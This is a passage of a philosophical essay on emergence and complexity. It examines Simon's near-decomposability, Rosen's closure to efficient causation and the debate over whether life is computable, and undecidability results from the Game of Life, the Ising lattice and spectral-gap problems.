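Simon defined a complex system, roughly, as one with many parts that interact in ways that are not simple. Even someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it hard to work out the properties of the whole system. He concluded that an "in-principle reductionist" may also be a "pragmatic holist". Such a person believes the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and their laws, but studies the whole directly because the derivation is too long.

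Near-decomposability makes this kind of holism manageable. Simon wrote that we can study how two nations affect each other without considering how each citizen of one interacts with each citizen of the other, which would mean a hundred trillion pairs if each nation had ten million citizens.

Simon's reductionist, like Kim's predictor, starts with the laws of interaction, no matter where anyone learned them. Simon's position therefore rules out the vertical condition but leaves open whether the horizontal one holds.

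Simon distinguished his holism from that of the physicist Walter Elsasser, who had argued in 1958 that the fine structure of protein molecules gradually influences a cell's behaviour at every level, so it cannot be averaged out as it can in a crystal. Simon replied that Elsasser had overlooked hierarchy. He argued that the features of the fine structure that control an organism's slow development should be separable from those that control its fast metabolism, and that biologists should not despair of tracing the causes. His reply is more a reason for hope than a refutation, because it assumes that organisms are nearly decomposable in the relevant respects, which Elsasser denied.

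### Whether near-decomposability explains apparent emergence

Cáceres Vázquez and Saborido (2017), in *Intervalos de cuasi-descomponibilidad y propiedades emergentes*, use Simon's idea to argue that emergence is only an appearance. Simon picked out subsystems by ignoring any link weaker than a small threshold, ε. Using several thresholds gives a series of levels, such as cubicles, rooms, houses and housing estates. On their account, scientists in each field work between two thresholds. They treat the systems below their level as closed boxes and record only a few averaged facts about what goes in and out. For example, a doctor who studies the control of blood sugar measures its concentration and ignores the positions of individual glucose molecules.

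They then try to explain the four features that people usually take as signs of emergence:

- **Unpredictability.** Averaging discards information, so laws about averages are inexact, and researchers may not know how much they have lost.
- **Novelty.** Surface tension and acidity are features of water that one can observe only when many molecules are present. They still follow from what the molecules do.
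- **The same property in different materials.** Physiologists call many different molecules haemoglobin because they all carry oxygen. One of its protein chains alone has 261 known variants, and some hold oxygen much less tightly than others.
- **Influence of the whole on its parts.** In a hybrid car, the battery drives the car, and the car's motion seems to recharge the battery. But at each moment the state of all the components produces their state at the next, and "the car's motion" is another description of those same changes.

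This is a plausible account of why scientists who work at one level are so often surprised. It is less effective against Broad, whose predictor has complete knowledge and averages nothing. Cáceres Vázquez and Saborido say that only the assertion of emergence prevents someone with enough capacity from deducing higher-level laws from lower-level ones. An emergentist could accept their thresholds and averages and still deny this, because sorting links by strength doesn't show where the laws governing those links came from. Their argument usefully removes one motive for believing in emergence, but it assumes that the deductions exist.

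They also criticise Simon on two points. The first is that the choice of ε is arbitrary. In a building like the first one above, the choice hardly matters, since any value between 0.01 and 1 picks out the same two rooms. It matters a great deal when there is no clear gap between strong and weak interactions, as they point out is sometimes the case with chemical bonds. A later paper, *Intervals of quasi-decompositionality and mechanistic explanations*, calls the choice of level "arbitrary but not capricious", which seems about right for such cases.

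Their other criticism is that Simon's second proposition fails if the system keeps producing new differences, as it would with a radiator in every cubicle. The four-cubicle example suggests that this is too strong. A heater that warms A1 by 10 degrees an hour keeps it about 5 degrees hotter than A2 for as long as the heater runs, so a single thermometer no longer describes room A. But the 5 degrees can be calculated from room A alone. The difference has little effect on room B, whose two cubicles end up about a fortieth of a degree apart. The temperatures in B still depend almost entirely on the average temperature in A, as Simon said.

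### Whether complex systems are really like this

Simon himself raised perhaps the most troubling objection. If some important systems are complex without being hierarchic, we may fail to notice or understand them, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we have. He left open whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss the parts that are not. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, because of the watchmaker argument.

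Wimsatt's work suggests how such a bias could arise. Researchers try different ways of dividing a system until it comes as close as possible to meeting the conditions for an aggregate, and the resulting parts then look natural. He repeats the mathematician Jack Cowan's joke that a biophysicist puts an organism in a blender and studies whatever stays the same. Laboratories do blend tissue and spin it in a centrifuge to collect large molecules. This leaves the molecules intact but destroys most of what depended on their arrangement.

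The watchmaker argument only partly answers this worry. It gives a reason to expect that complex things formed from stable pieces, but those pieces may not have stayed nearly independent. For example, the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They have since lost most of their genes, many of them to the cell's nucleus, and can no longer survive outside the cell. Where possible, it is better to measure the links without first deciding on the groups. Simon proposed charting who talks to whom in a society and looking for clusters. If there were no clusters, the chart would show that. The bias is therefore most worrying in systems too large to measure this way.

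Another objection is that weak links can have large effects. Wimsatt mentions Christiaan Huygens's seventeenth-century discovery that pendulum clocks hung from the same beam fall into step. Suppose one clock gains 10 seconds a day on the other, and the tiny pushes that travel through the beam can shift the rate of each by up to 6 seconds a day. Together these shifts can close a gap of up to 12 seconds a day, so in a simple model the clocks lock together. If each clock could shift by only 4 seconds, the total would be 8 and they would not lock.

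Wimsatt also lists the critical mass of nuclear fuel, where the effect is larger. If each neutron in a lump of uranium produced, on average, 0.99 new neutrons in the next generation, only about 43 neutrons would remain after 1,000 generations for every million at the start. If two such lumps were close enough that each neutron also produced an average of 0.02 new neutrons in the other lump, the total would be 1.01, and after 1,000 generations there would be about 21,000 times as many neutrons as at the start. Yet the link between the lumps would be only about a fiftieth as strong as the interaction within each one.

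Simon's propositions do not justify ignoring the link because it is weak, which would be a disastrous mistake. Over a single generation, leaving it out causes an error of about 2 percent, as the first proposition suggests. For the long run, the second proposition keeps the links and drops only the details inside each lump, and a calculation with two totals and two numbers gives the right answer. Even in the building, the rooms end up at the same temperature only because of the weak link between them.

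The remaining objection is that living and social systems are much more integrated than Simon supposed. Schierwagen thinks that brain scientists have taken near-decomposability for granted since Simon, and that projects to rebuild the brain from repeated columns of nerve cells depend on it. He describes it as the assumption that interactions between components contribute nothing appreciable to what the brain can do. Simon claimed less than this, because he held that the links between components are weak but not negligible. Simon also noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances. A column that looks separate under the microscope might therefore depend heavily on distant columns, and only measuring the connections could show whether it does.

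The blog post *Complex systems* makes a similar case about cities. Simon's reasons for expecting near-decomposability apply to things that somebody designed or that evolved from simpler stable forms. A city has some designed parts, such as its school administration, but truancy, crime and house prices result from many separate processes that affect one another. This undermines the reason for expecting cities to be nearly decomposable, though it doesn't show that they aren't. Simon had already found an exception in the economy as a whole, where household consumption has strong links to most industries and doesn't fit into any single block.

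All these disputes are about how strong the links are, so better measurements could in principle settle them case by case. Robert Rosen, by contrast, claimed that separating an organism into parts can destroy something essential regardless of how strong the links are.

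## Rosen on systems that cannot be taken apart without loss

An aeroplane has engines to push it forward and wings to hold it up, and engineers can test the two separately. A bird's wing does both jobs. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) remarked that no physical procedure can divide a bird's wing into one piece that gives thrust and another that gives lift. A. H. Louie and Roberto Poli repeat the example in a 2017 handbook chapter, *Complex Systems*, and add that holograms are the only artefacts similar to natural organs. But a helicopter's rotor also gives both thrust and lift, so the example doesn't distinguish organisms from machines.

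Rosen made a broader claim about fractionation, which means separating a system into parts that one can study alone and recombine without loss. Fractionation works for a torch's ability to light up, because the torch lights if it has a charged battery, an intact bulb and sound connections, and anyone can check these one at a time. Schierwagen writes such a property as a list of simpler properties, each belonging to one component, that together guarantee it. Rosen held that organisms have properties that do not break down this way, whether the links between their parts are strong or weak.

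### Three stars and their pairs

Rosen made a similar point about three bodies that attract one another by gravity. Without one of three stars, the other two might settle into ellipses around their common centre, and a star left alone would move in a straight line. Neither motion resembles that of the original three. Rosen concluded that nobody can understand a three-body system from its one-body and two-body pieces, because separating the bodies destroys the three-body motion.

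A physicist would answer that the law for pairs is enough, as it is for the moon's path under the pulls of the earth and the sun. Suppose three stars of mass m stand at the corners of a triangle with equal sides of length d. Each star feels two pulls of Gm²/d², where G is the gravitational constant. The pulls are 60 degrees apart, so they add up to √3·Gm²/d² towards the centre, which is d/√3 away. The stars can therefore circle the centre together at an angular speed ω given by

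ω² = 3Gm/d³.

For two such stars at the same distance from each other, ω² = 2Gm/d³, so the triangle turns about 1.22 times as fast as the pair. The physicist can work out from the same law that the triangle is also unstable. Most arrangements of three bodies move much less regularly, and she has to calculate their paths in small steps, but she doesn't need any new law.

The physicist split up the force on each star rather than the group of stars. Removing one star destroys the group's arrangement, but Broad's predictor may know that arrangement. The example is therefore an objection only to someone who records how the pieces move without ever looking for the law that governs their motion.

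### Encoding and decoding

Rosen's argument about organisms depends on what he meant by a model. A natural system is a piece of the world, such as a falling stone. A formal system consists of symbols and rules for deriving some from others, as in algebra. To model the stone, a physicist encodes it by writing h = 20 for a drop of 20 metres and g = 9.8 for the acceleration of gravity. She then uses the rule t = √(2h/g) to infer that t is about 2.02. Finally, she decodes this number as seconds on a stopwatch. The algebra is a model of the stone if this predicted time matches the time the stone takes to fall.

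The physicist has to choose the encoding and the decoding, because nothing in the stone or the algebra supplies them. She also chooses which features of the stone to encode. She ignores its colour, for example.

Rosen wanted a model's steps of inference to match the causes in the natural system. He used the term "simulation" for cases where only the results match. Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, illustrates the difference with two papers by Alan Turing. A machine passes Turing's 1950 test if its conversation could be mistaken for a person's, no matter how the machine produces it. In his 1952 paper, Turing proposed that patterns in embryos are caused by two substances that react and spread at different speeds.

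Siekmann doubts that modellers can usually achieve what Rosen wanted. They can't conclude that a model captures the real causes just because it fits the observations, since a model with quite different assumptions might fit them too. He also objects to saying that a system "has" models, because people make models for particular purposes and leave out whatever they don't need.

### Simple and complex systems

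Rosen called a system simple if every model of it is simulable, meaning that an algorithm of finite length can generate the model. He called a system complex if at least one of its models is not simulable.

This differs from the usual meaning of "complex". Louie and Poli illustrate the difference with the problem of inverting a matrix, a square table of numbers. A person can invert a small matrix by hand, and no computer could invert a large enough one, but the same algorithm works for both, so the large problem is only complicated rather than complex. They compare going from simple to complex with going from finite to infinite, which nobody can do by adding one thing at a time.

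Standish's *On Complexity and Emergence* (2001) gives an example of the disagreement this causes. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a rule about their neighbours. Small patterns called gliders travel across it. Standish counts gliders as emergent because the rule refers only to cells and neighbours, but says Rosen would have regarded them as complicated combinations of simple machines.

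According to Louie and Poli, a simple system has a single largest model, which is the sum of a finite number of smallest ones, and all its properties are fractionable. Someone who had the smallest models could therefore combine them to learn everything about the system. A complex system has no largest model, and simple models can only approximate it "locally and temporarily", as a flat plane approximates a curved surface. A plane touching a smooth earth is about 8 centimetres above the ground a kilometre from the point of contact, but about 800 metres above it at 100 kilometres.

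Louie and Poli are inconsistent about whether complexity belongs to the system itself. They first call the division between simple and complex systems absolute. Later they write that complexity depends on how people interact with a system, so that a rock is simple as a moving particle but complex for a geologist. This later view conflicts with a theorem they state, that a system is complex exactly when it contains a certain kind of causal loop, because studying a rock doesn't give it such a loop.

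### A system that makes its own makers

Rosen first described the loop in his theory of metabolism-repair systems, or (M,R) systems, which he began publishing in 1958. The construction has three steps.

1. A metabolic map f turns raw materials A into products B. One can think of f as an enzyme and write f: A → B. Enzymes wear out, so something has to replace f.
2. A repair map Φ uses the products to make f. If H(A, B) is the set of possible maps from A to B, then Φ: B → H(A, B), and Φ(b) = f for the product b that the system makes. But Φ wears out too.
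3. A replication map β uses f to make Φ, so β(f) = Φ.

This could go on forever, since β will also need replacing. *Closing the Loop* (2024) points out that with only f and Φ, the system contains what makes f but not what makes Φ. Rosen solved this by having the product b also serve as β. If only one repair map can turn b into f, then b and f together determine which repair map it is.

A toy version uses only the numbers from 0 to 4, with arithmetic that returns to 0 after 4, so 4 × 2 = 8 counts as 3. Each possible metabolic map is "multiply by n", and each repair map turns b into the metabolic map "multiply by m times b", for some fixed m. If the raw material is 2 and f is "multiply by 4", the product b is 3. The repair map with m = 3 turns b into "multiply by 9", which is the same as "multiply by 4", so it makes f. If this repair map is lost, it can be recovered from b and f, because it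 is the only one of the five possible repair maps that turns 3 into f.

This works only because the example allows so few repair maps. If a repair map could assign any of the five multiplications to each number, 625 repair maps would turn 3 into f. Critics have disputed whether Rosen's construction is possible, and others have answered them by building examples. Siekmann thinks the dispute is unnecessary. One can stipulate that some b serves as β, but then the loop is assumed of organisms rather than derived from metabolism and repair. Biologists would have to test whether real organisms have it.

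Rosen summed up the assumption by calling organisms "closed to efficient causation". The terms come from Aristotle. When a baker's oven turns dough into bread, the dough is the material cause and the oven is an efficient cause, because it does the work. The oven comes from a factory, so the bakery isn't closed. A closed system makes all its own efficient causes. Here f makes b, b makes Φ, and Φ makes f. The system is still open to materials and energy, since it would stop without A.

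*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) describes this closure as a fixed point, something an operation leaves unchanged. If one sets a calculator to radians, enters any number and keeps pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739, the number that is its own cosine. Similarly, the makers in a closed system together produce the same makers again. This definition of 0.739 is circular, but a calculator can still find the number, so circularity alone doesn't make something impossible to compute.

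### Why taking apart might not reverse putting together

Rosen distinguished two ways of modelling a system. An analytic model starts with the whole and lists some of its measurable properties. *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (Chu and Ho, 2006) gives the example of a car that one person describes by its speed and number of passengers, and another by its mileage and fuel. Combining the two descriptions gives a finer analytic model. A synthetic model starts with separately described parts and joins them into a whole.

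Rosen thought that analysing a machine retraces its assembly, but that analysing an organism does not, because each part that makes other parts lasts only as long as others keep replacing it. Separating the parts breaks this loop of replacement, and a list of the separate parts doesn't show which parts replace which.

This does not yet show that nobody could build such a system. Someone outside it could make f, b and Φ and put them together, much as a starter motor turns a petrol engine until the engine can keep itself running. A broken loop also does not prevent prediction if the predictor knows which part makes which. Rosen needed a further argument to show that a closed system cannot be described in terms of parts. He gave one in *Life Itself* (1991), which Chu and Ho reconstruct roughly as follows.

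1. If every model of a system is simulable, the system is a mechanism.
2. The analytic and synthetic models of a mechanism coincide, so it is a sum of parts that one can describe separately.
3. In such a sum, each function has a part of its own.
4. In a closed system, some part has two functions.
5. Splitting that part in two would leave some other part with no maker inside the system.
6. So a closed system is not a mechanism, and it has a model that no computer can simulate.
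7. Organisms are closed systems.
8. So organisms have models that no computer can simulate.

In Chu and Ho's diagram, f both turns A into B and makes Φ. If f consists of one part for each function, Φ must also have two parts to replace them both. But the part of f that makes Φ then has two things to make, and by the third premise it can make only one. Dividing the parts further repeats the problem.

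The fourth premise is not true of every closed system. Suppose three catalysts take raw materials from their surroundings, and the first makes the second, the second makes the third, and the third makes the first. Each has one function, and each is made inside the system. The premise holds only if the system must do something besides making its own parts, because it then has more functions than parts, and some part must do two things.

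### Chu and Ho's criticism and Louie's reply

Chu and Ho attacked the third premise. They imagined a grid like the Game of Life, with a pattern that works as a computer in the left half and nothing in the right half. Some cell on the left helps to carry out the computation. If the pattern moves to the right half, that cell does nothing. So even in a machine, what a cell does depends on the cells around it, and no description of the cell alone can reveal its function.

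Rosen's third premise is false if machines don't have to assign each function to a separate part. If they do, the computer in the grid is not a machine in Rosen's sense, although he counted computers as machines. Chu and Ho concluded only that organisms might be machines.

In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, Chu and Ho (2007) admitted that their earlier article lacked mathematical rigour. They attacked the second premise as well, arguing that for finite systems, analysis is never simply the reverse of synthesis. The example of two coins on a table suggests why. Someone can describe their state by saying how each coin landed, or by saying how the first landed and whether the two match. Both descriptions are complete, and in both cases neither half gives any information about the other. Yet the second description does not divide the system into the two original coins. If analysis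 need not lead back to the original parts even here, its failure to do so for organisms can't be what makes them different.

Louie declared the first criticism "null and void". He also insisted that Rosen had never said artificial life was impossible, only that life is not computable. Chu and Ho (2007), in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*, replied that they had been talking about artificial life in computers, where the difference hardly matters. The reply seems fair, since Rosen's argument would rule out a living program but not a living cell that somebody made from chemicals.

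Louie and Poli later played down the question of computability. They write that the only fact the proofs use about simulable models is that their programs have finite length. But a finite program can refer to itself. For example, programmers write short programs that print their own complete text, and John von Neumann designed a machine for a grid of cells that builds a copy of itself, including the part that does the building. So a causal loop doesn't obviously require a program of infinite length.

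### Programs that close the loop

In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart argued that closure to efficient causation is computable. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives the equations they took from Rosen's analysis. If A is a particular input and B its product,

B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = β(f), with β = B.

B appears both as a product and as a function, which is unusual in ordinary algebra but normal in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which any function can be the input of another. The lambda calculus can express everything a computer can compute and contains solutions to these equations.

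One very short solution uses a function K that takes anything x and returns a function whose output is always x. Let f be the function whose output is always K. Then f turns any A into K, so B is K. Applying K to f gives Φ, whose output is always f, so Φ turns B into f, as the equations require. A programmer can write and run this in a few lines.

This refutes the claim that no computer can represent the loop in these equations. We learn very little about organisms from it, because the output of f does not depend on its food, nothing wears out, and no reaction takes any time. Rosen's proof relied on the loop, not on any chemical details, which weakens a defender's possible reply that the equations leave out what matters about life.

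María Luz Cárdenas, Athel Cornish-Bowden and their colleagues added some chemistry with a hypothetical network in which three raw materials, S, T and U, combine to form two catalysts, STU and SU. STU helps make both SU and an intermediate, ST, and SU helps turn ST into STU. Both catalysts decay. In simulations the group published from 2010 on, the network maintained itself if it started with enough catalyst and died out otherwise.

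Taking a closed system such as this network apart causes a loss because it destroys the loop. If a chemist washes out both catalysts, the network can't restart, even with plenty of raw materials. But the chemist can still know the rate of each reaction, and equations built from those rates predict both this failure to restart and what the loop would have done if left intact.

Someone might object that none of these programs is closed, because nothing in them makes the computer they run on. A cell also depends on something it did not make, the laws of chemistry, but laws do not wear out as computers do. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) makes a related argument that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism, not on abstract computation. It points out that a model that correctly forecasts a storm is not a storm. Perhaps, for the same reason, a simulated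 cell is not alive. That would not matter to Broad's predictor, who only needs a correct forecast.

### Simon and Rosen compared

Simon's near-decomposability is a matter of degree, since treating subsystems as independent becomes a better approximation as the links between them weaken. Rosen's closure is all or nothing. A system is closed if every maker in it is itself made inside the system, however strong or weak the links are.

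A system can therefore be both nearly decomposable and closed. Suppose two automatic workshops consist entirely of tools, and each makes all the tools of the other, so together they are closed. A tenth of the tools wear out each year. If deliveries between the workshops stop, each still has 99.8 percent of its tools after a week, so an engineer can study one for a week as if the other did not exist. After ten years without deliveries, only about 35 percent of the tools are left.

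Red blood cells depend on the rest of the body in a similar way. A mature human red blood cell has no nucleus and can't make new enzymes, but survives about 120 days. A biochemist can study its metabolism for hours without considering how the body makes red cells, though nobody could live long without new ones.

All four combinations are possible, as the two buildings from the discussion of Simon, the workshops and the three catalysts show.

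| System | Nearly decomposable? | Closed to efficient causation? |
|---|---|---|
| Building with good insulation between rooms | Yes | No |
| Building whose rooms are linked as strongly as its cubicles | No | No |
| Two workshops that slowly replace each other's tools | Yes | Yes |
| Three catalysts that rapidly make one another | No | Yes |

Schierwagen proposes that Rosen's simple systems include Simon's decomposable and nearly decomposable ones, and that Rosen's complex systems correspond to Simon's non-decomposable ones. He warns that the two definitions can't be directly related, because Rosen's is about descriptions of a system and Simon's is about interactions within it. The warning is more convincing than the proposal, because two examples contradict the proposal if closure makes a system complex, as Rosen and Louie hold. The workshops are complex even though they are nearly decomposable.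 The poorly insulated building can't be divided into nearly independent rooms, but four short equations describe its temperatures and it has no causal loop of Rosen's kind, so it is simple.

Schierwagen uses the proposal to argue that reverse engineering the brain must fail. Besides the mismatch between structures and functions already mentioned, he cites findings that the cortex lacks a standard repeated circuit. This is evidence against a simple division of the brain into modules, but it doesn't show that the brain has a model no computer can simulate. He also argues that many different internal organisations could produce the same behaviour, so nobody can infer the organisation from the behaviour. That is a real difficulty for brain scientists trying to infer the parts from the whole, but not for someone who already knows the parts and their connections.

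### What observations could decide

One can test whether a system is nearly decomposable by measuring how fast disturbances fade within its subsystems and between them. A large gap between the two rates is evidence that it is, and the lack of such a gap under any reasonable division is evidence that it is not.

To test whether an organism is closed, a biologist would list everything that does work in it without being used up, then find out what makes each item. If even one necessary item comes only from outside, the organism isn't closed. Vitamin B12 may be such an item for humans, since two of our enzymes need it and our cells can't make it. The body isn't closed if B12 counts as part of the machinery, though it may still be closed if B12 counts as food.

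Siekmann notes that Rosen gave little help with such cases. A later theory by Mossio and colleagues replaces efficient causes with constraints, which control a process without being changed by it. Examples include enzymes and the blood vessels that direct the flow of oxygen. By that standard, vitamin B12 seems closer to a constraint than to a material the process consumes, since the enzymes that use it normally regenerate it in each cycle. Whether a system has Rosen's yes-or-no property may therefore depend on how we define a maker.

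Probably no observation could support the stronger claim that an organism has a model no computer can simulate. A computer can reproduce any finite record of measurements, if only by storing it. A particular simulation may fail only because its equations are wrong or its measurements are too coarse. Repeated success in predicting whole cells from separately measured parts would make the claim less interesting but would not refute it, because Rosen's followers can accept successful simulations as temporary approximations.

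Even if Rosen's claim about computability were true, it would not show that life is emergent in Broad's sense. A result can follow from known laws even if no computer program can work it out in every case.

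## When complete knowledge still does not allow a calculation

A predictor who knows all the parts of a system, all the laws that govern them and their exact arrangement may still be unable to work out what the whole will do. She knows more than Broad allowed his predictor, because it no longer matters where she learned the laws. But the calculation may be too long to finish, or there may be no method that works for every system of that kind. If her knowledge of the starting state is instead slightly inexact, small errors may also grow until they spoil the answer.

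### A glider and a shortcut

In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970, every cell of an endless square grid is alive or dead, and all the cells change together in steps. Each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. There are two rules:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

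A cell's next state depends only on a block of nine cells, so there are 2⁹, or 512, cases. Anyone who had seen each case once, in small patterns, would know every law of this world.

A glider moves like this, with black squares for live cells:

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
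| □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

In the first step, the top cell and the one at the bottom left die, because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells with three live neighbours come alive, one at the left of the second row and one in the fourth row. The other three live cells survive. The second and third steps change the shape again, and after the fourth the original shape returns, one cell lower and one cell further right. The rules are the same everywhere, so the next four steps must move it by the same amount. Anyone can therefore work out, without running the game, that after 4,000 steps a glider that meets nothing on its way will be 1,000 cells lower and 1,000 cells further right.

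The R-pentomino also has five live cells: two side by side, two in the row below shifted one cell to the left, and one beneath the right-hand cell of the lower pair. It spreads into a large, irregular cloud and settles down only after 1,103 steps, with 116 live cells, including those in six gliders moving outwards. Nobody knows how to get these numbers from the rules without working through the steps.

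In a 1997 article, the philosopher Mark Bedau called a property of a whole weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the system. The glider's position after 4,000 steps is not weakly emergent, because there is a shortcut. The fate of the R-pentomino seems to be weakly emergent, but there may be a shortcut that nobody has found, so Malaterre's demand for proof applies here too.

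There is a proof that no method can predict every Life pattern in vastly fewer steps than it takes to run the pattern. People have designed patterns that work as computers, using streams of gliders in which a glider stands for 1 and a gap for 0, so the game can run any computer program. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some problems a computer can solve in a certain number of steps can't be solved in vastly fewer. A method that could shorten the calculation that much for every Life pattern could also do so for every program, which their theorem rules out. The proof doesn't tell us whether the R-pentomino in particular has a shortcut.

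### Whether simulation counts as deduction

One objection is that every step of a simulation follows from the rules, so the whole run is a long deduction from the parts. Ryan puts this in terms of resolution. A simulation turns a fine description (the starting cells and the rules) into a coarse one (the outcome). Even if running the simulation is the most efficient way to find the outcome, it only reveals structure already hidden in the fine description. He concludes that weak emergence is a limitation of the observer and not a property of the system.

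Bedau accepted that a simulation is a derivation, and intended weak emergence to be compatible with deducing the whole from the parts. But he denied that weak emergence depends on the observer. Whether every derivation has to go through the steps is a formal question about the system, and the answer is the same whether or not anyone has found a derivation.

This seems right, because Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem covers every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. But Broad's archangel can perform any calculation, however long, so a weakly emergent property is not emergent in Broad's sense.

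Simulating the R-pentomino on another computer differs from merely watching it, because the predictor works out each step from the rules and could do the same with a pencil. Someone who only watched the pattern could report the outcome without knowing any rules. This difference matters because Broad does not let the predictor observe the kind of whole she is trying to predict, and the simulation is itself another R-pentomino, so running it might look like cheating.

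### The halting problem in a magnet

The second obstacle is more serious because even unlimited computing speed would not remove it. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. A modern version of his argument begins with the assumption that a program H can always determine whether a given program halts when its input is its own text. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program's text, runs H on it, and does the opposite of what H predicts. Given its own text, D runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

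If a program halts, running it will eventually show this, but we cannot prove that a program never halts by running it, however long we wait.

Any physical system that can run every program has the same problem. Suppose a Life pattern runs a program and sends a glider to a distant cell if the program halts. A general method for predicting whether such patterns ever bring that cell to life would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

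In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) extended this to the Ising lattice, an idealised magnet. The lattice is a grid of spins, each 0 or 1, and its energy is a sum of terms for single spins and neighbouring pairs. The ground state is the arrangement with the lowest energy.

With the right interactions, a ground state can do logic. In a simplified version, three spins a, b and c have the energy

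ab − 2ac − 2bc + 3c.

If a and b are both 1, this equals 1 − c, which is lowest when c is 1. For any other values of a and b, it is lowest when c is 0. So in the ground state, c is 1 exactly when a and b are both 1, even though no term involves more than two spins. The blocks that Gu and colleagues designed work on the same principle but need more spins, because only adjacent spins interact on a square grid.

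They joined such blocks so that each band of the lattice holds one step of a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life, and the next band holds the following step. A magnetic field along the edge sets the starting pattern. The ground state of the infinite lattice is then a complete record of an endless computation. They also added large blocks whose spins are nearly all 1 or nearly all 0, depending on the result of the computation at that point. These blocks dominate the average, so the magnetisation, the proportion of spins in state 1, depends on what the computation does in the long run. As a result, no general method can calculate the magnetisation of such lattices from their interactions.

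Gu and colleagues conclude that a "theory of everything" may not be enough to understand large-scale order, and that any large-scale law for these properties must be logically independent of the interactions between the parts. The second conclusion is too strong. The theorem excludes any general method for calculating the magnetisation of every such lattice, and a large-scale law that allowed this calculation would be such a method, whether physicists deduced it or guessed it from experiments. The theorem therefore does not support extra laws like the one Broad imagined for silver chloride.

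### A gap that appears at an unknown size

The spectral gap is the energy difference between a quantum system's ground state and the next state up, in the limit of ever larger systems. Whether there is a gap strongly affects how a material behaves at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no general method can determine whether a system has a gap.

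They considered square grids of quantum particles with the same interactions everywhere. Three finite tables of numbers describe such a system completely. For each whole number n, they constructed a system that has a gap of at least 1 if a certain universal computer halts on the input n, and no gap if it never halts.

1. The interactions force the grid into a pattern of squares of many different sizes, each holding a copy of the same computation. Larger squares have room for longer runs.
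2. Each copy that halts adds a little energy. If the computer halts on n, the number of squares large enough for it to do so grows with the area of the grid, so the total energy grows without limit. If it never halts, the energy stays below zero.
3. The full system has one state fixed at energy zero, and a continuous band of states that starts at the energy from the second step. If the computer halts, the band rises out of the way and leaves a gap above zero. Otherwise the band is at the bottom and there is no gap.

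Physicists usually study larger and larger samples and extrapolate, but this method fails for these systems. A grid may look gapless at every size a physicist tries, then have a gap of 1 when it is slightly larger. Cubitt and colleagues proved that there is no general way to calculate the size at which this happens. Extrapolating from the smaller grids would therefore mislead the physicist, who could still calculate the energy levels of the larger grid directly from the interactions.

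*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) extends these results to a family of systems that each have exactly one phase transition, at a point that no program can calculate. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) addressed a concern that the earlier proofs relied on the edges of finite samples. They defined the gap for an infinite system without edges and proved that it is still undecidable, even for a simple chain of particles. They also gave a method for calculating upper limits as close to the true gap as one likes. As with a halting program, a computer can therefore confirm one answer but not the other. If the gap is zero, the upper limits eventually fall below any positive number, but no general method gives lower limits that close in on a positive gap.

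Other recent work suggests that some of these systems are very sensitive to small changes. In 2020, physicists extended the original result to chains by using a marker particle that divides the chain into segments. Each marker raises the energy by half a unit, and each segment lowers it by slightly more than half a unit. For a segment of five particles the difference is less than a billionth of a unit, and it shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, proved that any increase in the energy of a marker, however small, makes the problem decidable. The increase is larger than this difference in all but the shortest segments, so a computer has only a limited number of cases to check. They think the two-dimensional systems may be less sensitive, because those rely on a rigid pattern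 of squares instead of an exact balance. A predictor with complete knowledge still has to allow for exactly balanced interactions, although a physicist may never find them in a real material.

### What follows for one system, or a finite one

Undecidability applies to a family of questions, not to a single one. For one particular system, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" correctly answers whether the system has a gap. The difficulty is proving which. Both Gu and colleagues and Cubitt and colleagues point out that for some systems the answer cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. If a proof always existed, a computer could find it by checking every possible proof in turn, and this would be a general method, which undecidability rules out. The argument does not identify any of these systems.

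Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, describes how to construct a system that cannot be proved frustration-free from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, if those axioms are consistent. A system is frustration-free if a single state gives every local interaction its lowest energy. For example, three neighbours that can each be only up or down, and that all have lower energy when they differ, are not frustration-free, because two of them must agree. In Shiraishi's system, the particles represent square tiles with marked edges, and mismatched neighbours raise the energy. He chooses the tiles so that they can cover the plane only if a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC never halts. If ZFC is consistent, the search never ends and the system is frustration-free at every size. But Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove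 their own consistency, so ZFC cannot prove that the system is frustration-free.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to a particular system with a large-scale property that does not follow from a complete account of its parts. Yet most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, and anyone who adds its consistency as an axiom can deduce the property. As Nagel held, what one can deduce depends on the theory, though here the missing premise is mathematical, not physical.

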